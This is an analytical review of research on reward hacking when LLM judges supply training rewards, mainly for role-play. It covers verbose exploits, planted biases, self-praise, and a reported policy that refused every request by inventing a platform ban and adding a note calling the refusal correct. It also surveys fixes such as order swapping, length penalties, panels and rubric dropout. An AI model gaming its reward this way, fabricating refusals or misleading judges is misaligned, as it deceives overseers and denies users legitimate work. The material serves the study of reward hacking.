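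The average reward from the judge rose during training to about 1.4 without reasoning and about 1.8 with it. Gandhi and colleagues then checked the models in two ways that didn't involve the judge. They calculated the average log-probability that each model assigned to real human turns, and they had two annotators compare 100 of each model's replies with the real ones, without knowing which was which.

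| Training | Log-probability of human turns | Typical probability per token | Win rate against the human turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 2.8% | 36.50% |
| Judge's scores, no reasoning | −4.4 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Judge's scores, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0.004% | 0% |
| Human turns, no reasoning | −1.72 | 17.9% | 47.25% |
| Human turns, with reasoning | −1.24 | 28.9% | 49.75% |

The typical probability is e raised to the power of the log-probability, and is best read as an average per token. A low figure doesn't prove that a model writes badly, because a policy that always gave the same excellent reply would assign most human turns a very low probability. The annotators' choices are stronger evidence. The untrained model beat the human turn in more than a third of comparisons, while neither judge-trained model won any. With no wins in 100 conversations, a true win rate above 3 per cent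 is unlikely for either judge-trained model.

The judge-trained models wrote far too much. They reaffirmed earlier details, asked needless clarifying questions, repeated recent turns word for word, and used parentheses to offer several possible replies at once. Filters stopped some of the simpler exploits, but adding a reward based on length led to new ones.

Some of these habits would be rewarded even with a perfect judge, because a completeness score doesn't penalize extra material. Suppose the real line is "No rooms. Try the stable." The policy doesn't have access to this line, but if Hobb says "Two silver (or: we're full) (or: there's the stable)", his reply is more likely to contain the right information than any sensible single line. The similarity score should have penalized such a reply, and a better judge might have scored it lower on similarity. Gandhi and colleagues report that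 all the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that cost too much to use in training. But those replies came from policies trained on the small judge's scores, and a policy trained on Claude's scores might have learned to exploit Claude's weaknesses instead.

The training formula probably didn't cause the long replies, since the researchers used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by reply length. The KL penalty did little to constrain the policy. The paper gives β as 0.001 in one place and 0.01 in another. Even at 0.01, an extra 0.1 of reward multiplies a reply's odds by about 22,000 under the formula for the optimal policy.

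The models in the last two rows of the table never met a judge. One simply learned to make the real human turns more probable, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The other also learned to reason, using the inequality

log p(y | x) ≥ average over z of log p(y | x, z)

Here x is the conversation, y is the real next turn, and z is reasoning the model writes between them. The model writes sixteen pieces of reasoning for each conversation. Training reinforces those that make the real turn more probable and also raises that turn's probability directly. Gandhi and colleagues call this treating the reasoning as a latent variable. In one conversation, a child tells their mother about being ill. The fine-tuned model suggested that the child go to the doctor, while the model with latent reasoning had the mother call the doctor and stay at home.

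Reasoning therefore helped when the target was human speech and hurt when the target was the judge's score. The log-probabilities exaggerate the advantage of training on human turns, because that training directly optimises them. The win rates are a fairer comparison, but with 100 conversations their margin of error is about ten points either way, too wide to distinguish 47.25 from 49.75 per cent.

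The small judge had passed an indirect check against human scores before training began. On 50 samples, Claude's scores for similarity and completeness correlated with human scores at more than 0.5. On another 100, the small judge's scores correlated with Claude's at more than 0.5. These results guarantee very little about how the small judge's scores relate to human scores. If both correlations were exactly 0.5, the correlation between the small judge and people could be anything from −0.5 to 1.

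For role-play, the experiment's biggest limitation is that the speakers had no profiles. Annotators chose the more natural and appropriate reply, and the speakers didn't have to sound like particular characters. The experiment shows that a policy can score well with a weak judge while losing the ability to talk like a person, but it can't show how much a profile in the judge's prompt would have helped.

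### When two judges drift apart

Most tasks have no human-written turn for comparison, so researchers often track a stronger reference judge's scores during training, as Yang, Guo and colleagues did.

A constant gap between the two judges may only mean that one gives higher scores. Suppose that before training, the training judge gives Hobb's replies an average of 0.70 and the reference judge gives them 0.60. If the averages after training are 0.85 and 0.75, both judges' scores show the same improvement. If the reference judge's average is instead only 0.62, the gap has grown from 0.10 to 0.23, and the policy is probably writing more of something that the judges score differently.

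The gap between a training judge's scores and a reference judge's can widen without any reward hacking if the reference judge uses less of the scale. If it uses half as much, a real improvement that raises the training judge's score by 0.10 would raise the reference score by only 0.05. A reference score that falls while the training score rises is stronger evidence of reward hacking. Even that is only a disagreement between judges, and the reference judge could be the one that is wrong.

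### Checklists for medical and science questions

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used this method on questions that each had its own list of weighted criteria. The judge marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share it marked as met. The researchers trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separately on medicine and science, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Their reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

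On the untrained policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 per cent of medical criteria and 75.8 per cent of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on about 92 per cent in both subjects.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score climbed steeply while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed much the same rise in medicine under GPT-4o-mini.

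That share can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes. Suppose 39 of 100 newly credited criteria are mistakes. If the policy then improves more slowly, and the next batch has the same 39 mistakes but only 21 real gains, the share rises from 39 to 65 per cent. The rise is therefore weaker evidence than the results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. There, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving to the end.

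The judges wrongly marked criteria as met in three ways, which were about equally common. They accepted an answer that did only part of what a criterion required, assumed something that wasn't in the answer, or accepted an answer that only matched the criterion's general topic. In the first kind of mistake, a judge might mark "names a price and demands payment in advance" as met when Hobb only names a price. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. The number of mistakes grew as training went on, but the kinds of mistakes stayed the same.

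Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the criteria were removed. This drop shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria. With GPT-4o-mini, it stopped shrinking partway through training, at about the time the panel's score peaked, while the training score kept rising. The measure can show that a policy has stopped learning the criteria, but it can't show that the criteria are bad.

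Bad criteria had a large effect. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the criteria, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

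A likely reason is that about 90 per cent of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something. Listing the facts an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. Role-play rubrics can have the same imbalance. A rubric that gives points for emotion, action, a reference to the character's past and a step forward in the plot would reward a much longer reply than Hobb should give, even if the judge applied every criterion correctly.

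The reversal also shows why a panel of strong models isn't ground truth, since the panel's preference depended on its instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues call the panel a stronger reference, and they found that its members agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But they tested agreement on individual criteria, which doesn't establish which overall preference people would share.

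### Biases planted on purpose

Researchers can interpret the gap precisely if they know exactly what separates the two scores. In the experiment where Wang, Hao and colleagues added biases to a judge, the training score was the judge's ordinary score plus 0.5 whenever a reply had a certain feature, so the average gap is half the share of replies with that feature. A gap of 0.05 means that one reply in ten has the feature, and a gap of 0.45 means that nine in ten do.

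The judge was Qwen3.5-27B and the policy was the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The features were certain words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the reply itself. The researchers tested each feature on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to produce the feature while its ordinary score levelled off or fell. It did not learn to produce blessings on the instruction tasks or the fixed format on the medical questions, perhaps because it rarely produced them there.

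The delay before hacking began ranged from 68 to 478 steps, and was shorter when the feature that earned the bonus tended to appear in good replies early in training. On the instruction tasks, the policy began to exploit the bonus for certain words at step 116 and the one for self-praise only at step 478. Early in training, successful replies contained the words slightly more often than unsuccessful ones did, and contained self-praise less often. With only six cases the pattern is tentative, but it makes sense, because training reinforces everything in a good reply, including the feature. A role-play policy might pick up sighs and meaningful glances quickly for the same reason, if its better replies already contain them.

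Rewarding self-praise did the most damage. The policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without the added bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for praising itself. The judge without the added bias still had whatever biases it started with, so its score was also only a proxy for quality.

Developers can accidentally introduce a bias through the wording of a rubric. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus write two rubrics for each of twenty values, one emphasising the value, such as supportiveness, and the other emphasising its opposite. None of the instructions mentioned flattery, but the rubric for supportiveness rewarded replies that validated the user's views. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on each rubric, then counted inappropriate agreement using a separate grader that had information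 about whether the user's claims were sound.

Models trained to emphasise a value showed inappropriate agreement more often than their counterparts, by 0.34 percentage points at step 10, 1.07 at step 250, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000. For supportiveness, the difference reached 5.98 points. The same grader scored both policies, so its general leniency cancels out in the comparison. The grader's judgements matched people's on about 92 per cent of the items the researchers checked.

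The effect is small, and the researchers had looked for values likely to produce it. Among twenty values picked at random, some rubrics reduced inappropriate agreement. Still, the result is a reason to read role-play rubrics closely. A criterion such as "responds to the user with empathy" would suit many characters, but a model would lose points under it for playing Hobb accurately.

### Judges that reason before they score

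A judge that reasons before it scores might be harder to fool. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with general requests. They had GPT-OSS-120B, the reference judge, score about 164,000 replies from 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others also learned to copy the reference judge's reasoning. Each of these judges supplied the reward for training three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

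Most policies trained with judges that didn't reason eventually got the top training score of 9, but their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. A larger judge only delayed the fall. Neither a KL penalty nor detailed criteria written by the reference judge prevented it.

With the reasoning judges, the scores from both judges rose together, sometimes to very high levels, so training looked successful when measured by the gap between them. But when the researchers read the replies, they found that the Llama 3.1 8B model trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to refuse requests. Asked for an essay on habits to change in order to succeed, it claimed that a platform policy forbade writing of any kind. It then marked the end of its response, added a note that the refusal was correct, and made up a policy banning that specific request. The researchers inspected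 more than 100 examples, and all of them used this strategy.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had taken no part in the experiment. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 scored this policy at 89.6 per cent, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and well above Gemini 2.5. The reference judge still failed to detect the pattern after the researchers rewrote its prompt to warn against it. Another policy, trained with a judge that compared replies in pairs, inserted false requirements into the user's request and then satisfied them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as genuine.

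The two scores may have stayed close partly because the reasoning judges were trained on the reference judge's reasoning and could have inherited its errors. When reasoning judges were trained without that reasoning, the gap between the scores widened, as it did with judges that didn't reason at all. A widening gap is a good reason to suspect reward hacking, but a gap that stays small doesn't rule it out, because two similar judges can both give a bad reply a high score.

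The usual agreement test wouldn't have predicted these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the reference judge, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.94. A larger judge that had written criteria but didn't reason scored 89.72, yet the policies trained with it still did badly under the reference judge. The test used replies from a fixed set of models, none of which had been trained against the judge for a thousand steps.

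A refusal would look strange coming from Hobb, but a policy could still praise its own reply. It could have him say "Two silver. Pay now" and then add a note that the reply was perfectly terse and true to his profile. A judge that believed the note would score the reply higher, though no player would want to read the note.

### Training on characters

*Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in role-play itself. As the rewards rose, the policies kept producing stock gestures, thoughts and lines that could have belonged to many different characters. The judge, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, scored both the policy's private reasoning and the character's reply. Its rubric covered conversation, consistency with the character, interaction and narrative progress.

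The researchers tested the trained models on CoSER, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. These are the scores before and after training with GRPO:

| Policy | Average before | Average after | Fidelity before | Fidelity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.31 | 45.82 | 37.42 | 34.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.11 | 45.42 | 35.72 | 34.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.69 | 43.32 | 30.22 | 35.08 |

For both Qwen models, the average went up while fidelity to the character went down. A developer who looked only at the average would think that the role-play had improved. For Llama, fidelity also rose, perhaps because it started so low that almost any training would have helped.

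These figures suggest, but don't establish, that the judge caused the drop in fidelity. The trained models also used a new reasoning format that the untrained ones did not, and Xu and colleagues found that such formats can hurt weaker models. GPT-4o-mini is also a poor reference. It was the easily exploited judge in the medical experiment, and in the earlier tests of edited scenes, its CoSER scores often rose by ten points when nothing had changed. Averaging over many conversations removes much of that noise, but the one-point drop for Qwen3-4B could still be due to chance.

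Xu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how GRPO uses the score. If Hobb growls "Two silver" and then sighs and gazes into the fire, a high score reinforces the sigh as much as the growl. Their method, RAPO, measures how much the profile changes the policy's uncertainty at each token. At tokens where the profile matters, RAPO strengthens the reward for a good reply and softens the penalty for a bad one. With the same judge, fidelity was 37.50 for Qwen2.5-7B and 39.32 for Qwen3-4B, both higher than with GRPO. For Llama it was 33.99, slightly lower than with GRPO.

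Five doctoral students also compared conversations from twenty scenes for each policy. They preferred RAPO to the untrained models 70 per cent of the time and to the other training methods 55 to 60 per cent of the time. Every comparison involved RAPO, so the results don't show whether the students thought the GRPO models had become less faithful to their characters.

*HER* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result with a reward model that writes criteria for the scene at hand, compares two replies on each criterion and then picks a winner. The model agreed with experts on 93 per cent of one set of pairs, compared with 60 per cent for a version that used fixed criteria and scored each reply separately. On another test of 800 pairs, the version the paper describes as balanced was only 74 per cent accurate.

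The balancing was a response to a shortcut that the reward model learned in its own training. With unbalanced examples, it increasingly rated the same reply better on every criterion. Given Hobb's two replies, such a model would rate the warm one better on fidelity because it was better on plot. The share of comparisons in which each reply was rated better on at least one criterion fell from 18.0 to 6.2 per cent with unbalanced examples, but stayed at about 70 per cent with balanced ones.

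To train the policy, Du and colleagues compared each new reply with one from a frozen copy of the model. A win earned +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. This probably limits how far a bias can push the policy, because if one sigh is enough to beat the frozen model every time, a second sigh adds no reward.

The policy could still become repetitive. In one run, 96.3 per cent of replies used the same arrangement of thoughts, actions and speech by step 50. In a run with more varied starting data, the most common arrangement stayed at around half of replies. The reward model may have favoured the arrangement that became dominant in the first run, but training can also amplify whatever a policy already does most, and the original dialogues used one arrangement about 75 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues saw a related narrowing under GRPO, where the policy's word choices became steadily less varied.

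In HER, Du and colleagues report a gain of 30.26 points on CoSER over the original Qwen3-32B, but little of it came from the reward model. Imitating the prepared dialogues added 28.06 points, and training with the reward model then added 2.20, raising the score from 50.92 to 53.12. The CoSER judge was a larger model from the same Qwen3 family as the policy and the reward model, so it may share some of their preferences.

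In that last stage, the fidelity score on CoSER rose from 49.78 to 52.78. On a second benchmark, from MiniMax, the company where some of the researchers work, the overall score rose from 58.44 to 65.73 and the characters repeated themselves less. But the score for staying in character barely changed, from 69.42 to 69.03, and the score for avoiding abrupt plot turns fell by more than six points. The stories became livelier, but the acting scored as more faithful only on CoSER. Du and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some forms of reward hacking.

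The direct evidence from role-play is limited to stock phrases that persisted as rewards rose, a drop in fidelity in two of three GRPO runs, and a tendency to settle into one template. Nobody seems to have published a study in which a training judge, a judge from another family and human readers all score the same characters at regular points in training, which would settle the matter. Results from other tasks suggest that the gap between judges would widen in role-play too. That inference is reasonable because the role-play studies use the same kind of training and judges of similar strength, but it doesn't establish the size of the effect or the exact habits. Repeated affirmations and needless questions would damage the portrayal of Hobb more than that of an ordinary speaker. A judge with his profile in its prompt has a better chance of detecting them than the small judge used for everyday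 conversation had, provided that it gives the profile more weight than its general preferences.

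## Trials of changes to the judge

A developer who suspects that a judge's scores are training the model to make Hobb sigh can change how the replies are presented to the judge, adjust the scores afterwards, or train a different judge. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on assistant tasks.

### Swapping the order

The remedy that takes the fewest resources targets position bias. The developer shows the judge each pair twice, in opposite orders, and accepts a winner only if the same reply wins both times. Zhou, Huang and colleagues apply this rule to score prompted judges on general benchmarks, counting a verdict as correct only if it is right in both orders.

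The developer then has to decide what to do with verdicts that reverse when the replies are swapped. For example, the judge that picks whichever of Hobb's replies comes first in 30 pairs out of 100 otherwise agrees with readers, who prefer the terse reply 73 per cent of the time. Swapping exposes those 30 pairs, and the terse reply wins 51 of the other 70. Counting each reversal as half a win for each reply gives the terse reply 66 per cent, and the fitted reward gap is still only 0.67. Discarding the reversals gives 73 per cent and restores the gap of 1. But in practice, judges reverse themselves most often on closely matched pairs, so the remaining pairs make readers' preferences look clearer than they are.

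Swapping the order of replies is harder with group scoring, because sixteen replies can appear in about 21 trillion orders. Rotating the list until every reply has occupied every place takes sixteen calls, as many as scoring each reply alone. Averaging the scores from two random orders takes only two calls and halves the variance that position adds.

These changes don't affect other biases. A judge biased toward long replies will pick the warm innkeeper in both orders, which may make its verdict look more trustworthy than it is.

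### Scoring sixteen replies together

Comparative Policy Optimization, or CPO, is the method that Ye and colleagues developed for training role-play models. It targets the unstable scores that a judge gives when it sees one reply at a time. A training step works like this:

1. The policy writes sixteen replies to the same dialogue.
2. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, reads the profile, the scene, the dialogue and all sixteen replies. It analyses and ranks them, then gives each a score from 0 to 1.
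3. A program takes points off long replies.
4. The GRPO formula turns the resulting scores into advantages for the update.

The GRPO baseline had the same training configuration, so the main difference is that its judge scored each reply separately.

To test the scoring, the researchers had people and three judges score five replies to each of 50 dialogues. Scoring the replies together raised the judges' correlation with human scores by 25 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, 21 per cent for GPT-4o and 15 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen2.5-72B, which had the smallest gain, supplied the rewards in training. The training groups were also three times as large as those in this test, so a reply's position in the list could have affected its score more.

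The gains from training on rewards were small. The table shows average scores on two Chinese role-play benchmarks, each with its own trained judge. "Before" is the model after it had learned from example dialogues but before that training.

| Policy | CharacterEval: before | GRPO | CPO | CharacterBench: before | GRPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.29 | 3.30 | 3.36 | 3.33 | 3.41 | 3.49 |
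| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.38 | 3.37 | 3.38 | 3.57 | 3.55 | 3.59 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.20 | 3.16 | 3.20 | 3.29 | 3.31 | 3.36 |

On CharacterEval, two of the three CPO models only matched their scores from before CPO training. CPO beat GRPO on Llama only because GRPO made the model worse. On CharacterBench, CPO improved all three models, though Llama and the larger Qwen gained no more than 0.07.

Comparisons of whole conversations favoured CPO more clearly, although human readers favoured it less strongly than the judge did. But those conversations used the same character profiles as the training, so they show that CPO helped with characters the policy had trained on, and are weaker evidence that it would help with a character a user has just invented.

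Ye and colleagues also used group scores to choose pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO). The 7B Qwen model trained this way scored 3.47 on CharacterEval, up from 3.29 when the judge scored replies separately. Llama's gain was smaller, from 3.44 to 3.49. These DPO models outscored the CPO models on both benchmarks, but their replies had grown to an average of about 128 tokens, the maximum allowed. The researchers suspect that the extra length inflated the scores. If so, the benchmarks have the same bias that the training was meant to control, and a gain of 0.06 is hard to interpret without knowing how long the replies were.

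### Does group scoring reduce noise or bias?

Scoring all the replies in one call should reduce noise. A judge that scores them in separate calls may apply a more lenient standard in one call than in the next. In a single call, a lenient standard raises every score in the group, and GRPO removes that shift by subtracting the group's average.

The higher correlations can't show whether bias fell too. Suppose that quality, bias and noise vary independently across replies, with variances of 1, 1.5 and 1.5. The judge's scores then have a correlation with quality of

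1 / √(1 + 1.5 + 1.5) = 0.5

A gain of 25 per cent would raise this to 0.625. Removing 96 per cent of the noise variance and none of the bias would produce that gain, and so would cutting both roughly in half. To tell these two cases apart, a researcher could score the same group several times to measure the noise, then pad one reply to see whether its score rises.

If only the noise falls, the standard deviation in the GRPO formula shrinks, so the advantages reflect both quality and bias 25 per cent more strongly.

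CPO's training runs suggest that the length bias persisted. Without the penalty in step 3, the average reply reached the maximum length within a few steps, even though the judge compared replies side by side and had instructions to "severely punish overly long answers". The training formula may have contributed to this growth, because it penalizes bad replies less when they are long.

Group scoring also doesn't change the rubric. CPO's judge must focus on how appealing a reply is to the user, and consistency with the character is one of seven criteria, alongside plot twists, immersion and interaction. A judge that applied these criteria perfectly might still prefer the warm innkeeper to Hobb.

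### Corrections for length

CPO's penalty depends only on the number of tokens in the reply, n. With a maximum length M and a buffer C, the penalty is

- 0 if n ≤ M − C
- (M − C − n) / M if M − C < n ≤ M
- −1 if n > M

The program adds this to the judge's score and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Ye and colleagues set M to 128 and C to 60, so the penalty starts above 68 tokens. A reply of 100 tokens loses 0.25, one of 128 loses 0.47, and one of 129 scores 0. With this penalty, the average length stayed under control throughout training.

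Between 68 and 128 tokens, the penalty for 50 extra tokens is about 0.39, far more than the bonus of 0.1 in the earlier example. Below 68 tokens there is no penalty, so the bias remains. If Hobb gave four equally good replies of 10, 28, 46 and 64 tokens, a judge with that bonus would still give the shortest an advantage of −1.34 and the longest +1.34. Hobb would stop rambling, but his replies could still become six times as long as they should be. The penalty would also take 0.41 from a narrator who needs 120 tokens to describe a burning city.

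A separate length limit for each character would suit role-play better. The developer could set a range based on the length of the character's lines in the novel, or have people set one from the profile, and penalise replies outside it. A policy could still pad its replies within the range, so the judge would have to detect that padding.

Scores for whole conversations can need a correction in the other direction. CoSER's judge deducts points for each flaw it finds, and longer conversations have more room for flaws. A character who makes one mistake every five turns makes three in fifteen turns and six in thirty, even though the acting is equally good. Dividing the deductions by the number of turns would remove this disadvantage, but a policy could then improve its average by adding turns in which nothing happens.

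In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) limit the effect of a judge's bias without removing its cause. They first measure how far the judge's scores move when a reply is changed in a way that shouldn't matter, such as reformatting. They then pull all the scores towards a central value and add random noise, choosing the amounts so that such a change will rarely move the final scores by more than a set limit. On an assistant benchmark, the adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61 to 99 per cent with the original rankings.

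This makes sense for a leaderboard, where a tiny lead should not look decisive, but it would not help group-relative training. If the developer pulled all of Hobb's scores towards the centre by the same factor, the GRPO formula would stretch them out again, and the only lasting change would be the added noise.

### Panels of judges

A panel averages the scores of several judges, preferably from different model families, to reduce noise and the biases that only one judge has. Suppose a GPT judge gives a reply an extra 0.3 for sounding like GPT, and judges from two other families do not. Averaging reduces that bonus to 0.1. If all three judges give an extra 0.1 for length, averaging does not reduce it.

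The murder-mystery study, with three judges from different companies, gives a rough idea of how much a panel can gain. For a panel of k judges, the correlation with human ratings is

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

where r is a single judge's correlation with people and ρ is the correlation between judges. With r at the earlier estimate of 0.55 and ρ at 0.68, the middle of the reported range, three judges give the study's 0.62, ten give 0.65, and no number of similar judges can exceed 0.67. In terms of pairs, going from three judges to an unlimited number would raise the share ranked as people rank them from about 71 to 73 per cent. What the judges get wrong together sets the limit, so a fourth judge is worth adding only if it makes different mistakes.

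Yang, Guo and colleagues cite earlier work on reward models that also concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. A developer worried about self-preference could do better by leaving out any judge related to the policy, the training dialogues or the simulated user. This removes the related judge's bonus completely, whereas a panel of three that includes it leaves a third of the bonus.

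### Training judges against biases

Zhou, Huang and colleagues tried to train the biases out of judges. They started with ordinary pairs of a better and a worse reply. For biases towards features such as length, flattery and confidence, GPT-4o wrote extra bad replies that contained subtle errors but prominently displayed the favoured feature. GPT-4o then checked that the original good reply was still better, and this check removed 11.9 per cent of the new examples.

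A prompted judge, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained first on a small set of GPT-4o's written reasoning and then using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. Reward models were trained to score the good reply above all of the bad ones at once. The table shows the results in per cent, with bias sensitivity measured as in the earlier handicap tests.

| Judge and training | Bias sensitivity | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on edited pairs | JudgeBench |
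|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 26.9 | 71.8 | 61.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without bias examples | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with bias examples | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B reward model, standard | 31.2 | 79.8 | 60.0 | 60.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B reward model, with bias examples | 9.3 | 77.2 | 83.7 | 56.6 |

Training the prompted judge with the bias examples roughly halved its sensitivity compared with the same training without them. It also lowered the judge's JudgeBench score by 3.7 points and its scores on three other benchmarks by smaller amounts. The reward model's sensitivity fell by more than two thirds. Its training objective also changed, but a separate comparison on Qwen showed that the examples caused most of the reduction.

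The accuracy on edited pairs is suspiciously high. A judge that ignored length and flattery should do about as well before the edits as after them. Both trained judges did more than five points better after the edits, when the worse reply displayed the feature being tested. They may have learned to treat the feature as a sign of a bad reply, which would have been a reliable rule in training because the extra replies that displayed it were always worse. The benchmark's filter may also have made the edited pairs easier, because it kept many of them only if a strong judge still got them right. Testing the judges on pairs where the *better* reply is long or emotional would help distinguish these explanations.

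The risk is greater in role-play than in the assistant tasks used here. Strong emotion, swagger and flattery are faults in an answer about square roots, but they may suit the profile of a courtier or a pirate captain. A judge trained to penalize them could lose its bias against Hobb and become biased against many other characters. To avoid this, the training data should include the same reply under two profiles, one where it is right and one where it is wrong, so that these features alone never predict the label.

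OffsetBias, an earlier training dataset designed to reduce bias, did much less in this trial, lowering the sensitivity of a Qwen reward model from 33.3 to 29.6 per cent. A reward model trained on similar data came last in the role-play benchmark described earlier, so developers should test any debiased judge on role-play before using it for rewards.

### A second model that checks the verdict

Developers can't retrain a closed model, and telling it to avoid a bias achieves little. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) tried such instructions on Llama 3.1 70B in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*. Accuracy rose from 56.2 to 57.6 per cent on a test of length bias and fell from 86.1 to 85.6 per cent on a test of emotional-tone bias.

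A Reasoning-based Bias Detector is a small model that checks a judge's verdicts for bias and writes out its analysis. If it finds a verdict biased, the judge uses the analysis to produce a new one. This repeats until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a set limit. The detector was trained on about 1,670 examples of a larger model's reasoning about biases involving length, position, emotional tone and claims about what most people prefer.

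An 8-billion-parameter detector raised the accuracy of eight judges by an average of 18.5 points. Much of the gain came from the length test, where GPT-4o rose from 71.6 to 91.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B from 20.2 to 92.0 per cent.

The length test was extreme, however. Each pair had a correct answer to a mathematics problem, with no working and an average length of two tokens, and a wrong answer with working that averaged 139 tokens. A judge that preferred the wrong answer was therefore partly showing a preference for explanations. A detector could also pass by always favouring the short answer, so the researchers ran a reversed test in which the longer answer was always right. A version trained only to output "biased" or "not biased" fell to zero accuracy because it had learned the wrong rule from one-sided training pairs, while the version that reasoned remained accurate.

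Much of the benefit may come from giving the judge a second opinion on the mathematics. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.6 to 76.4 per cent when it saw only the detector's label, and to 91.2 per cent when it saw the full analysis, which compares the two answers. A fair control would give the judge an equally long analysis from the same small model, without any mention of bias.

The gains shrank on two outside benchmarks, where the 8B detector added only 1.0 to 2.1 points on average, while a 14B version added 4.6 to 11.1. For position bias, the 8B detector raised the share of pairs that judges got right in both orders by 7.2 points on average, but one can find the inconsistent verdicts without a detector by swapping the replies.

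The researchers could label a verdict as biased because they knew the right answer. For role-play, they would need pairs of replies for which readers can agree on the better one, and the detector would have to interpret the character's profile correctly. Otherwise, its feedback to the judge might mislabel a preference for a curt Hobb as a bias against friendliness.

### Dropping criteria at random

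When a judge works from a rubric, a policy can learn tricks that satisfy the same criteria every time. Rubric Dropout, the method of Yang, Guo and colleagues, makes those tricks less dependable. At each training step, the program randomly removes some of the criteria and computes

reward = total weight of the kept criteria that the judge marks as met / total weight of the kept criteria

The judge scores all sixteen replies to a prompt on the same reduced list of criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The list changes at the next step and always has at least three criteria.

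The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the models on separate benchmarks. The table shows the average scores, in per cent, that Claude gave the models late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Policy | Medical: no dropout | About 30% | About 50% | Science: no dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
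| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The science results are promising, especially for the largest model. The medical gains could be due to chance. Nearly every figure comes from a single run, but the researchers ran the 4B medical policy with 50 per cent dropout twice. One run scored 26.2 and the other 23.1, slightly below the run with no dropout.

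Dropout slowed the reward hacking but didn't stop it. On science questions, Claude's score for the 8B policy fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points when dropout removed half the criteria. The peaks were close, at 67.5 without dropout and 69.8 with it, so a developer could get most of the benefit without dropout by stopping training at the peak. Finding the peak requires a second judge, however, and Claude cost at least twenty times as much as the training judge.

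The method works less well when several criteria reward the same thing. Suppose that Hobb's rubric asks for "emotional depth", "expressive body language" and "a vivid reaction", and the judge accepts a sigh for all three. If the program drops each criterion half the time, it drops all three in only one step in eight. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group as a unit. The sigh would then go unrewarded in about half the steps. Grouping raised Claude's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain, for the 4B medical policy, comes from one pair of runs, and in the other pair grouping did 1.1 points worse.

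The method wouldn't correct a judge that scores long replies more generously on every criterion, because any subset of the criteria would have the same bias. It also needs a long rubric. The medical rubrics averaged about 30 criteria, whereas CPO's judge has seven and gives one overall score. If only one criterion says that Hobb must be curt, and it is dropped half the time, the warm innkeeper could win in those steps. The researchers suggest exempting essential criteria, but haven't tested this.

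### When one correction creates another bias

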